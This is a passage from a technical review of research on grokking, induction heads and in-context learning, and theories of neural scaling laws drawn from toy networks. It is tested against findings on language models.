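Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, found a case this account can't explain. Their two-layer network grokked modular arithmetic without weight decay, and its weights grew while it did so. They argue that what matters is how soon a network starts to learn new features. If the weights w stay close to their starting values w₀, the output is approximately

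f(w₀) + ∇f(w₀) · (w − w₀)

In this "lazy" regime, the network only recombines the features it had at the start. That can be enough to fit the training data but not to generalize. In the later "rich" regime, it changes the features themselves.

They controlled this with a single number, α, which multiplies the network's output. When α is large, tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the training data, so the features hardly change. Raising α lengthened the delay, and lowering it removed the delay, including in the transformer of Nanda and colleagues. Large initial weights also make a network lazy, which could explain the results in *Omnigrok*.

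The theory also explains why the amount of data matters. One task was to learn the square of a weighted sum of D inputs. A lazy network needs on the order of D² examples to generalize, but one that learns features needs only on the order of D. With 100 inputs, the lazy network needs roughly 10,000 examples and the feature-learning network roughly 100. A network trained on 1,000 examples can therefore generalize only by learning features, and it will grok if it starts learning them late.

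*Position* (2025) accordingly describes grokking as a special case of a poorly initialized network. But lazy training can't be the only cause, because Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression, which has no features to learn. They also induced it on arithmetic tasks by adding input dimensions with irrelevant information.

Weight decay seems to be one of several things that can end the delay in generalization. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) notes that without weight decay, the move from lazy to rich training tends to come much later and less sharply. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal link between weight size and delayed generalization as still unclear.

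### When rounding stops the training

Networks without weight decay often fail to generalize at all, and part of the reason may be how computers round numbers. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, from 2025, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues point out that a network that already gets every training example right can keep lowering its loss just by making its logits larger. Suppose there are two possible answers and the right one is ahead by 17. The softmax then gives it a probability of

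1 / (1 + e⁻¹⁷) ≈ 1 / 1.00000004

When the network's probability for the right answer gets close enough to 1, standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. The loss for that example becomes zero, the gradient for the right answer disappears, and learning can stall before the network has generalized.

To test this, they replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly, and networks grokked without any regularization. They also designed an optimizer that removes the part of each update that only scales up the weights, and networks trained with it generalized without the long delay. So on these tasks, weight decay helps partly by keeping the logits small enough for training to continue. This experiment is stronger evidence against the need for weight decay than the original million-step run, because it also shows what was blocking generalization.

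### What the network has learned before the jump

Progress measures show that the general solution affects the output before test accuracy rises. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, looked for traces of it even earlier, in the weights of ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no attention. Swaroop trained the networks on addition modulo 97, using 30 percent of the pairs, and saved each network when it first got 99 percent of its training pairs right. At that point, it got none of the held-out pairs right.

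Swaroop then found the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights and its phase, and replaced the weights with perfect waves that matched both. For the input weights, Swaroop used square waves, which switch between two values, because ReLU networks learn something close to this shape. The rebuilt networks got 85 percent of the held-out pairs right. The same procedure applied to random weights gave about 1 percent, the level of guessing.

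The method worked even on networks that never generalized. When 30 percent of the training labels were wrong, the finished networks got 0.4 percent of the held-out pairs right, and the rebuilt ones got 95.8 percent. However, the rebuilding supplies part of the solution by assuming that every neuron should follow a single wave and giving all the waves the same height. When Swaroop kept the heights and biases the early networks had learned, accuracy fell to between 37 and 63 percent, depending on the amount of label noise. The frequencies and phases were already in the weights, but the networks were not yet using them to solve new problems.

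This agrees with Nanda and colleagues' observation that the final frequencies play no part in the output during memorization. A study by He and colleagues found something similar in a network trained on 75 percent of the pairs for addition modulo 23. During memorization, all the frequencies in each neuron grew at different rates, and weight decay later removed the weaker ones. But the network's weights as a whole kept growing during the first part of generalization, whereas those in Nanda and colleagues' transformer were already shrinking before test accuracy rose.

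Their experiment also shows that the test set can make generalization look easier than it is. The network adds its two inputs, so it gives the same answer for 3 + 8 and 8 + 3. If it has memorized one, it gets the other right without having learned the rule. With 75 percent of the pairs in training, about three quarters of the held-out pairs are training pairs in reverse order. He and colleagues found that after memorization the network got these right and failed on the other held-out pairs.

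Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) measured what changes while the training loss stays level in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*. They trained 20 ReLU networks on addition modulo 31 and chose the period to study, steps 4,500 to 12,000, before starting the runs. Over that period, the networks got every training pair right and their training loss varied by less than 8 percent, but held-out accuracy rose from zero to between 92 and 98 percent. The share of the hidden neurons' activity that depended only on the sum of the two numbers rose from about 2 to 12 percent.

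They also fitted a separate output layer to the hidden neurons, using only the training pairs. This layer reached 90 percent on the held-out pairs by step 6,500, at least 3,000 steps before the network's own output did. The hidden neurons therefore contained useful features well before the network made full use of them.

The flat loss depended on an unusual training method in which every update has a fixed length, however small the gradient. The loss was high, at about 1.5, which corresponds to a typical probability of 22 percent for the right answer. When the researchers changed the update rule for the hidden layers in deeper networks, generalization still occurred, but the loss kept falling while the networks generalized.

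### Looking for grokking in language models

By 2022, Liu and colleagues had seen no clear signs of grokking in large language models. They suggested that language may have no clean best representation, and that a pretrained model doesn't have to learn its representations from scratch for each new task.

Wang, Yue and colleagues used a task closer to language in their 2024 paper *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*. They trained a transformer from scratch on invented facts and on conclusions that combine two of them. For example, if Ann's teacher is Ben and Ben's employer is Cora, then the employer of Ann's teacher is Cora. They held back some of the conclusions and, as in the original study, compared accuracy on these with accuracy on the training set. The transformer learned to draw new conclusions only after training far past the point where it had fitted the training set.

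The speed of grokking depended on the ratio of two-step conclusions to single facts in the training data, not on the total amount of data. Even after grokking, the transformer could not combine facts that had never appeared in any two-step training example. Grokking on this task is evidence that the phenomenon extends beyond arithmetic, but the network was a toy model by the definition used here, trained on many passes over artificial data.

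Li, Fan and Zhou studied actual pretraining in their 2025 paper *Where to Find Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, using saved versions of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters that sends each token through a few of its many "expert" blocks. The model's improvements on benchmarks in mathematics, code and general knowledge came after its loss on groups of training texts had leveled off, and this process happened at different times for different kinds of data. After the loss leveled off, the routes that texts took through the experts also became simpler and more alike.

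That delay differs from the one Power and colleagues measured. Their held-out problems came from the same small table as the training problems, so a model could improve on them only by finding the rule behind the table. A benchmark differs from the training text in content and format, and OLMoE kept training on new text after its loss on the earlier text had leveled off. Its benchmark performance could have improved because of that later text. Ruling this out would require a second model that trains only on repeats of the earlier text from that point on.

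Training in a single pass over the data leaves little room for grokking as first defined, in which a model fits its whole training set and generalizes only later. Each passage is new to the model, so its loss on the next batch already measures generalization to similar text. Repeated passages are an exception, as are fine-tuning runs that go over a small dataset many times. In either case, a model might grok while its overall loss falls smoothly.

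Weak weight decay is a less convincing explanation for the absence of grokking in pretraining. At the highest rate used for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, decay alone would shrink the weights to about a third of their size in 50,000 steps, and the model trained for at least 350,000 steps. Decay therefore has time to act, but for most of the data the model has no memorized solution to remove.

Evidence on individual abilities is limited, although Fu and colleagues found that number representations improved smoothly during pretraining. *Do machine learning models memorize or generalize?*, an article by Google researchers, leaves open whether larger models also generalize suddenly.

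The long delay is an artifact of the setup, because it disappeared when Nanda and colleagues trained on new examples of the same task instead of a small fixed dataset. It may still occur in language models wherever training repeats a small amount of data. The claim that a general solution forms gradually before it shows in test accuracy doesn't depend on a long delay. Interventions support this claim in several kinds of small network, all trained on modular addition. For language models, the changing routes in OLMoE provide at most correlational support, since nobody has identified a general solution in those routes or removed it to see whether the benchmark scores fall.

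## How many layers does in-context copying need, and do large models use the same circuit?

Suppose a story introduces a family called Dursley, and a tokenizer splits the name into "Durs" and "ley". When "Durs" appears again, a language model will usually continue with "ley", even if the name never occurred in its training text. This copying is the simplest form of in-context learning, and it doesn't need the gradient descent that linear attention can perform on regression problems. Elhage and colleagues found a circuit in attention-only transformers that copies this way using two attention heads in different layers.

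### One head looks back and another copies

Call the two tokens A and B. The text so far is "A B … A", and the model has to produce B.

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. At B, it reads A and writes A's identity into the residual stream. That position now holds both the current token, B, and the token before it, A.

2. In the second layer, an induction head works at the later A. Its query describes the current token. Its keys come from what the previous-token head wrote, so each key describes the token *before* its own position. The query for A therefore matches the key at B, and the head attends to B.

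3. The induction head copies the token it attends to, which raises the logit of B.

The circuit works for any A and B. When Elhage and colleagues gave a two-layer model a random sequence of tokens repeated three times, its induction heads still attended to the right tokens. If A has not occurred before, no key matches, so the head attends to the first token and does almost nothing, like the dormant heads that produce attention sinks.

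In a transformer with one layer, the keys come straight from the embeddings. The key at B can reflect B and its position, but not that A came before it. Elhage and colleagues found that one-layer models learned skip-trigrams instead, which are rules of the form "if A appeared earlier and the current token is B, then C is more likely". Most of these rules also copied earlier text. For example, if " Ralph" appeared earlier as one token and the current token is "R", the model favors "alph". But such a rule works only for combinations the model learned in training, and it can misfire. A head that makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at" also has to favor "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the current token affects where the head attends, but what the head adds to the output depends only on the token it attends to.

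### What a single layer rules out

*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that no small one-layer solution exists. The failure of trained one-layer models couldn't establish this, because training might have missed a solution. For a one-layer transformer with h heads, m dimensions and p bits per number to copy correctly in every sequence of n tokens, h × m × p has to grow at least in proportion to n. With two layers, h and m can stay fixed, and p only has to grow with the logarithm of n.

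The proof uses a guessing game. Alice has a list of k bits, and Bob has to name the bit at a position that only he knows. Alice may send him one message. It needs at least k bits, because she doesn't know which bit he wants. They can turn the game into a copying problem by building a sequence together. Bob puts a "?" in front of the bit he wants and a 0 in front of each of the others, and the sequence ends with another "?". If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the middle one, the sequence is

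0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?

The token that followed the earlier "?" is 0, which is the bit Bob needs. In a one-layer transformer, each token's contribution to a head's output at the final "?" depends only on that token and its position. So Alice can add up the contributions of her own tokens and send Bob the totals, which take roughly m × p bits per head. Bob adds the contributions of his tokens and gets the answer. If h × m × p were much smaller than k, Alice's message would be shorter than the game requires, so such a transformer can't exist.

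The theorem shows that a one-layer transformer of fixed size can't copy perfectly in arbitrarily long texts, but this doesn't fully explain why the toy models failed. A layer with 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16-bit numbers has an h × m × p of about 147,000, so the theorem doesn't rule out copying in sequences of 100,000 tokens. It also doesn't cover copying that is only usually right. Training difficulty probably matters too, since Sanford and colleagues cite experiments in which one-layer transformers were hard to train on this task and two-layer ones were not.

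The proof also assumes that each key depends on a single token. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, changed this by letting each head mix the key at position j with the key before it:

new keyⱼ = s · keyⱼ + (1 − s) · keyⱼ₋₁

Here s is a learned number between 0 and 1. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier in training. Copying therefore needs keys that carry the previous token, which takes a second layer in a standard transformer. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are also enough to match the last k tokens, for any k, instead of only the last one.

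### A jump early in training

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning in language models of every size. They measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text, since a model that uses its context well should predict later tokens better. They defined an induction head as one that, on repeated random sequences, attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises the logit of the attended token.

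*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* followed 34 transformers through training and measured how much lower their loss was late in a text than early on. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. At 0.4, a model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability late in a text as early on. Induction heads appeared in the same period. Some predictions became worse, as expected from copying. After two mentions of "Mrs Dursley" in the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models gave less probability to "Mrs Potter" than they had before the rise.

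However, both changes could have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the model may first learn to combine its layers at this point, which would make many other circuits possible at the same time. Ablation is a better test. When they removed the induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning disappeared. It also fell sharply in small models with MLPs, but there the heads might matter partly because the MLPs use their output. They did no ablations on their largest models and had only about 15 snapshots of each one's training, so they grade their evidence for those models as weaker.

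| Claim about induction heads | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also examined individual heads in a model with 13 billion parameters. One head copied random sequences, but also attended to the corresponding words when the same sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another helped label pairs such as "April frog" (a month and an animal) by attending to earlier pairs of the same kind. About 65 percent of its attention went to the correct positions. These heads can evidently match by meaning as well as by exact token, but it's unclear from a few examples how much of the model's in-context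 learning depends on them.

Different circuits can also produce the same behavior. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of another method in GPT-2, which adds position information to the residual stream. In this method, an earlier head finds the previous A and copies its position, and the induction head attends to the position after it. This also takes two layers, but the earlier head changes the induction head's query instead of its key.

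### Training data can prevent copying

Two layers are enough for the circuit, but training doesn't always produce it. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained 12-layer transformers on images of handwritten characters. Each input contained eight images with their labels, then a ninth image for the network to label. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either memorize the labels or look for a matching image in the context. To test for in-context learning, they showed the network new characters with the arbitrary labels 0 and 1.

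The networks learned from context only if the data included many rare characters and were bursty, meaning that a character tended to appear several times in one input. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 improved in-context learning and reduced memorization. Recurrent networks of the same size didn't learn from context even with suitable data.

Text also has a few very common words and many rare ones. Chan and colleagues imitated this by making the frequency of the r-th most common character proportional to 1/r^α. A larger α weakened in-context learning, but with α near 1, roughly the value for natural languages, the network could both memorize the common characters and learn new ones from context. When all characters were equally frequent, it did only one or the other.

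### Copying can fade

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained for up to 50 million steps and found that in-context learning emerged and then disappeared, even though the training loss kept falling and every training example could be solved from the context. Wider networks and more characters slowed the decline, while depth had no consistent effect on it.

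This is roughly the reverse of grokking, because the model first uses a general method and later relies on memorized answers. One possible reason is that softmax attention always gives some weight to the wrong tokens. A head that scores the right token 5 points above each of 16 others still gives those others about 10 percent of its attention combined. Memorized labels don't have this problem, so training can keep lowering the loss by relying on them.

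As research on grokking would suggest, a penalty on squared weights, which is closely related to weight decay, kept in-context learning from fading, apparently because memorizing the labels takes larger weights. When the penalty was too strong, in-context learning faded again and the model didn't memorize the labels either. Weight decay helped when applied to the MLPs or to the part of the model that processes the images, but not when applied to the attention layers alone.

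A follow-up study, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), examined what replaces copying, using a two-layer attention-only transformer and only two labelled images per input. Suppose character X had label 24 during training and Y had label 25, and a test input swaps the labels. Given X, the network output 25 early in training, following the context. Later it output 24, the memorized label, but only if 24 appeared somewhere in the context.

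The heads in the second layer hardly changed during this switch. Earlier versions of the network behaved much as before when given the second layer from the end of training. Instead, the first layer changed, as its previous-token heads began attending to the current token. A network can therefore stop learning from context while keeping heads that look like induction heads, so finding such heads isn't enough to show that the whole circuit is in use.

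In the same study, copying persisted if the context contained exactly the same image as the question, rather than another drawing of the same character. This also held in 12-layer networks throughout training. Text usually meets this condition because a repeated word generally produces the same tokens. Literal copying may therefore last in language models, though matching by meaning could be less stable.

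In 2023, Singh and colleagues knew of no documented case of fading in a large language model, and had not tested such a model themselves. The evidence since then is mixed. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) reports that the ability to learn about entirely new tokens from context appears early in the pretraining of language models and soon disappears. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) followed OLMo3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and Apertus models with 8 and 70 billion. One test swapped the labels in the prompt's examples, so that a model had to follow the prompt instead of its usual associations. During pretraining, the models switched back and forth between following the prompt and following those associations. On most of the study's tests, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 did better after 4.5 trillion tokens than after 4.9 trillion.

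In-context learning in large models can thus get worse with more training, but these results show fluctuation rather than the lasting loss seen in small networks. The evidence that weight decay prevents fading comes only from small networks.

### Copying is not the same as learning a task

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how well a model predicts later tokens. Many other researchers use the term to mean few-shot learning, in which a prompt shows several solved examples of a task and the model has to solve a new one. For example, after "France: Paris" and "Japan: Tokyo", the model should complete "Australia:" with "Canberra", which it can't copy because the word isn't in the prompt.

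Other researchers had traced few-shot learning to function-vector heads, whose output represents the task. Researchers find these heads by averaging each head's output over many prompts for one task, inserting that average into prompts with shuffled answers, and measuring how much it raises the logit of the correct answer.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of the models, the top 2 percent of induction heads and the top 2 percent of function-vector heads did not overlap. But function-vector heads typically scored higher on the induction test than 90 to 95 percent of all heads. Removing induction heads could therefore impair in-context learning simply because some of them also carried function vectors.

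To separate the effects, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, then did the reverse. They tested each model on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads that were not function-vector heads did about as much harm as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads that were not induction heads clearly lowered accuracy, and the gap widened with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, removing either kind did about the same harm.

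The result was the opposite on the measure that Olsson and colleagues used. In models above 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more for predicting later tokens, though the gap narrowed as the models grew. Much of the apparent conflict between the two studies therefore comes from using the same name for two different abilities.

The comparison somewhat favors function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt selected these heads for their effect on few-shot tasks, but selected induction heads only by where they attend in random text. It therefore isn't surprising that removing function-vector heads lowers few-shot accuracy, even on tasks not used for selection. The difference in selection doesn't explain why removing pure induction heads did so little harm in the larger models.

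Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads may still help models to learn the more complex function-vector heads. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, about when Trott saw previous-token heads emerge in small language models. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000, and many of them had started out as induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt saw no function-vector heads turn into induction heads. Nobody has tested their suggestion by blocking induction heads during training.

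Later results are partly consistent with this. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same division of labor in three models, but induction heads mattered more when a model had gained layers during training or used the same layers repeatedly. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) reports that in SpiritLM, a model of speech and text, removing the heads that best matched repeated patterns greatly reduced in-context learning. Some of those heads may also have been function-vector heads. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found strong induction heads in all eight small models it examined. Removing the top one harmed copying, but removing the MLP in the same layer harmed it about as much or more, so even copying may need more than the two heads in the toy circuit.

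Models also learn to copy earlier in training than they learn harder forms of in-context learning. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tested saved versions of OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and both could copy a label repeated in the prompt from the earliest version tested. The larger model needed up to 630 billion training tokens to learn to find a label that appeared only once, by matching its class, and the smaller model had not learned to do this after 4 trillion.

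### A circuit that carries "+1"

The two-step arrangement can do more than copy tokens. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave language models example sums that added 1 to each answer without saying so, such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5. For 3 + 3, the model should answer 7. In the main accuracy tests, the right answer never appeared in the examples, so the model couldn't just copy it.

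The computation for off-by-one addition in Gemma-2 9B was traced by patching activations along individual paths between heads. In the example "1 + 1 = 3", the model has already prepared the answer 2 at the "=", but the next token is 3. Previous-token heads at the 3 attend to the "=" and appear to record the difference between the two answers. At the final "=", a later group of heads attends to the answers in the examples and adds the "+1". Heads in the last two layers then seem to combine this with the ordinary sum.

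With 16 examples, Gemma got 86 percent of the answers right. When the researchers replaced the output of six of the "+1" heads with their output from ordinary addition, accuracy fell to zero and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the output of six random heads had little effect. Each of the important heads supplied part of the function. One raised the logit of the next number up, for example, and another lowered the logit of the original number. When the researchers added the output of nine such heads while the model processed a prompt that only asked it to repeat a number, its answer went up by one.

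Ye and colleagues found similar groups of heads in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and found the mechanism in other tasks, including base-8 addition. The circuit differs from the copying circuit, where the previous-token head determines where the induction head attends. In off-by-one addition, the path they traced runs through the value vectors, so the previous-token heads affect what the later heads carry. In Llama 2, these later heads are in layers 29 to 31, separate from the known function-vector heads, which all come before layer 20. Few-shot learning therefore seems to use several groups of heads, depending on the task.

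On this evidence, the existence of induction heads in large models is confirmed. Researchers have found them in language models from 70 million to 13 billion parameters, and removing them harms copying or the prediction of later tokens in models of up to 7 billion. The exact circuit from the two-layer models is only partly confirmed, since GPT-2 seems to use a variant and MLPs contribute in at least some models. Olsson and colleagues' hypothesis that induction heads explain most in-context learning was too broad. It holds for the prediction of later tokens in small attention-only models, which have few other ways to use their context. But in models above 1 billion parameters, heads that only copy contribute little to few-shot learning.

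## Which theories of scaling drawn from simplified networks hold for language models?

Researchers can look for an induction head in a large model and remove it. Other theories drawn from toy models predict a number instead, such as how fast the loss falls as a network grows. The loss of language models follows a fairly regular pattern, called a scaling law:

L = L₀ + C / N^α

Here N is the number of weights, and L₀ is the loss that remains at any model size because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α sets how quickly the loss falls toward L₀ as N grows. With α = 1/3, a model with eight times as many weights has half as much loss above L₀. One theory attributes this pattern to interference between features, and another to skills that a model learns one at a time. A third theory predicts how training settings should change as a network gets wider.

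### Interference that shrinks with width

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, start from the toy model of superposition, and the main step in their argument is geometric. The squared coordinates of a unit vector in m dimensions add up to 1, so if its direction is random, each averages 1/m. The overlap of two unit vectors is the coordinate of one along the direction of the other, so the squared overlap of random unit vectors also averages 1/m. The toy network's error from interference grows with the squared overlap, so doubling the width m should halve the error.

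Training can't improve much on random directions. For n unit vectors in m dimensions, the average squared overlap is at least

(n − m) / (m(n − 1))

The pentagon reaches this minimum, which is 0.375 for n = 5 and m = 2. For 50,000 vectors in 1,000 dimensions, the minimum is 0.00098, only 2 percent below the value for random vectors, 0.001. A network can still distribute the overlap unevenly among features, and it performs better when the common ones overlap less.

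This argument applies only if the network stores all its features. Liu and colleagues used weight decay to control whether it did. Ordinary weight decay shrank many feature vectors to almost nothing, and the network kept roughly the m most common features, which they call weak superposition. To get strong superposition, they made weight decay negative, which pushed every vector toward length 1. They trained networks with 10,240 independent features and 8 to 1,024 dimensions, using three patterns of feature frequency.

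| How frequency falls with rank | Exponent for width, strong superposition | Does weak superposition give a power law? |
|---|---|---|
| Exponentially | 1.01 ± 0.05 | No |
| As 1/rank^1.2 | 1.0 ± 0.1 | Yes |
| Linearly | 0.89 ± 0.05 | No |

In weak superposition, nearly all the loss comes from the features the network has dropped, so the loss depends on how common those features are. In strong superposition, the loss falls roughly as 1/m for all three patterns. But when feature frequency falls faster than about 1/rank^1.5, the rare features dominate the loss and the exponent depends on the data again.

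### Measurements on language models

To compare this with language models, Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature. They examined the output matrix, which has one row per token, in models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families with about 70 million to 72 billion parameters. No row had a length near zero, so by this measure all the models were in strong superposition. Token frequencies fell roughly as 1/rank, which is within the range where the toy model predicts an exponent of 1.

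The average squared overlap between rows also fell roughly as 1/m, though the data were too noisy to fit a line. This is weak evidence, because a matrix of random numbers would show the same trend. The test could have failed only if the tokens had been strongly clustered.

The loss is a better test. Liu and colleagues measured it on four text collections and fitted a single width exponent for all the models, with a separate constant for each combination of model family and collection. The exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04. They also derived an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 from published results for DeepMind's Chinchilla models. Both are close to 1, but about two standard errors below it.

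However, wider language models are usually deeper too. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) finds that loss also falls roughly in inverse proportion to depth, and attributes this to many similar layers averaging out one another's errors. A model's size N is roughly proportional to width² × depth, so if depth grows in proportion to width, both effects make loss fall as N^(−1/3). An exponent near 1 for width therefore isn't enough to determine how much of the improvement comes from reduced interference.

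Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, try to separate the effects with a formula that has one term for training time τ, one for width and one for depth ℓ:

L = c₁/τ^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ + L₀

The paper fixed the exponents in advance and fitted only the coefficients, and the resulting formula agreed well with the Pythia and Chinchilla results. Letting the time exponent vary in four Pythia models gave values between 0.31 and 0.37, which supports the predicted 1/3. The evidence for width is weaker. For Pythia, the paper fitted the width term, the depth term and L₀ to just six models, a range of sizes it acknowledges is limited. The Chinchilla models provide a better test because they come in more shapes, but a good fit with fixed exponents doesn't show that other exponents would fit worse.

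Liu and Gore also describe a rival view, in which the exponents come from the statistics of the data. One such theory predicts an exponent of 0.14 to 0.19 for the amount of training data, which matches the early part of language-model training, but the loss falls faster later on. Liu and Gore suggest that both theories could be right, each for a different stage.

Shi and colleagues object that measurements of the output matrix don't identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. They propose testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when researchers alter the width or the feature statistics. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) also notes that the classical analysis of overlaps concerns a single bottleneck, while a language model passes information through many layers.

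### When a network is too narrow

The toy model itself doesn't always follow the 1/m law. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) gave it 10,000 equally common features and varied the width. Narrow networks stored one group of features and ignored the rest, although nothing in the data distinguished the two groups. Wider networks stored a larger share, and the loss fell approximately as 1/m only once the networks were wide enough to store every feature.

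The explanation is a trade-off. Dropping a feature costs the same amount of loss at any width, while storing it adds interference that shrinks with width. The two costs balance at a critical width of roughly

E × log(n/E)

where n is the number of features and E is the average number active at once. With n = 10,000 and E = 50, this is about 265, up to a constant factor. When some features are rarer than others, the critical width is larger, because the network stores the rare ones last.

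Nobody knows n or E for language, so we can't yet use this formula to tell whether a given language model is wide enough to store all its features. Every token has a vector of substantial length, but tokens are only the easiest features to count. Guo and colleagues cite one result that fits their account, from a study that trained narrow models to imitate a larger language model. When the width was below a critical value of this form, the loss hit a floor.

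### Does weight decay remove superposition?

Liu and colleagues suggest that developers could improve models by encouraging superposition, and they expect ordinary weight decay to work against it. The features in their toy model are independent, so under weight decay the network can do little to shrink its weights except drop some features.

But weight decay favored helpful overlaps in experiments by Prieto and colleagues, where features often occurred together. Its effect in the original toy model may therefore depend on the assumption that features occur independently.

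Language models reach strong superposition without negative weight decay. Liu and colleagues suggest this may be because their loss function differs from the toy models' and rewards giving even a rare token a vector that points away from the others. They cite a transformer design that keeps its vectors at length 1 and trains faster, but that result doesn't isolate the effect of superposition. A direct test would train otherwise identical language models with different amounts of weight decay, then compare their loss and how much their vectors overlap.

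### Skills learned in order of frequency

A different theory gives the same result as weak superposition, with skills in place of features. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a language model's knowledge consists of separate units, or quanta, such as a fact or the ability to continue a numbered list. They make three assumptions:

- A model either has a quantum or lacks it.
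- Models learn the most useful quanta first.
- The frequency with which text calls for the k-th quantum is proportional to 1/k^(α+1).

Suppose that each prediction needs one quantum, and that lacking it always costs the same amount of loss. A model with the first n quanta then has a removable loss proportional to the total frequency of the rest:

Σₖ>ₙ 1/k^(α+1) ≈ 1/(αn^α)

If every quantum takes up the same number of weights, n is proportional to N, and the removable loss falls as 1/N^α. The loss curve is smooth because it is the sum of many small jumps.

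The theory also predicts how loss depends on the amount of data. If a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn each quantum, D training examples are enough to learn about D^(1/(α+1)) quanta. The loss should therefore fall as 1/D^(α/(α+1)), more slowly than it falls with model size.

Michaud and colleagues first tested this on a task built to meet their assumptions. It has 500 subtasks, each of which is to determine whether the sum of three particular bits is odd or even. The frequencies of the subtasks follow a power law, so some appear much more often than others. Small networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly in order from most to least frequent, while their average loss fell smoothly. This shows that the proposed mechanism can produce a scaling law, but not that language has the same structure.

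### Looking for quanta in language models

Michaud and colleagues then measured the loss on about 10 million individual tokens in seven Pythia models. On some tokens, the loss dropped sharply at one model size. On most, it fell gradually over several sizes. They attribute the gradual cases to tokens that take many quanta to predict. This is possible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because enough small drops can approximate any smooth curve. The sharp drops might be noise, since the study had only one training run per size.

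To look for the quanta, "The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" analyzed 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well. For each token, it calculated how the model's weights would have to change to improve the prediction, then grouped tokens for which these changes were similar. Many groups had a clear theme, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. If the groups are quanta, their sizes should follow the assumed power law.

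The way loss fell with model size implied a slope of −1.08, but the measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. That uncertainty is too large for a useful test, because a slope of −1.08 means that doubling a model's size cuts the loss by about 6 percent, while −1.24 means about 15 percent.

The expected slope is uncertain. It comes from an exponent of 0.083, which seems to describe the whole loss, including the unpredictable part. Liu and colleagues, who subtracted a constant first, found an exponent for width that corresponds to about 0.36 for the number of parameters. With that exponent, the expected slope would be −1.36, which also agrees with the measurement.

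The relation between the exponents for model size and data is a stricter test of the quantization model. A reanalysis of the Chinchilla results found an exponent of 0.35 for model size, from which the quantization model predicts 0.35/1.35 = 0.26 for data. The original Chinchilla paper reported 0.28 for data, but the reanalysis found 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), which shares authors with the original theory, also concludes that the quantization model predicts the exponent for size well but usually underestimates the one for training steps.

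Later work has questioned the assumption that quanta are separate. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) points out that researchers can identify quanta only after training, that the quanta they find often don't correspond to interpretable skills, and that the theory largely ignores how skills build on one another. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power law of subtasks from more basic assumptions, but suggests that networks learn the subtasks gradually and in parallel.

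The claim that sudden jumps are hidden within the average loss has better support. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites a study that split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that did not show in the average. Induction heads also appear fairly suddenly. But some abilities can appear suddenly even if most knowledge accumulates smoothly.

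Researchers use the theory to explain other results. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses it to argue that architectures able to express more kinds of computation should scale better. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) derives a law for training on repeated text from the idea that extra passes over a corpus add no new rare skills, which would make a larger model less helpful when unique data are scarce. Both papers assume that quanta exist, so neither tests whether language models have them.
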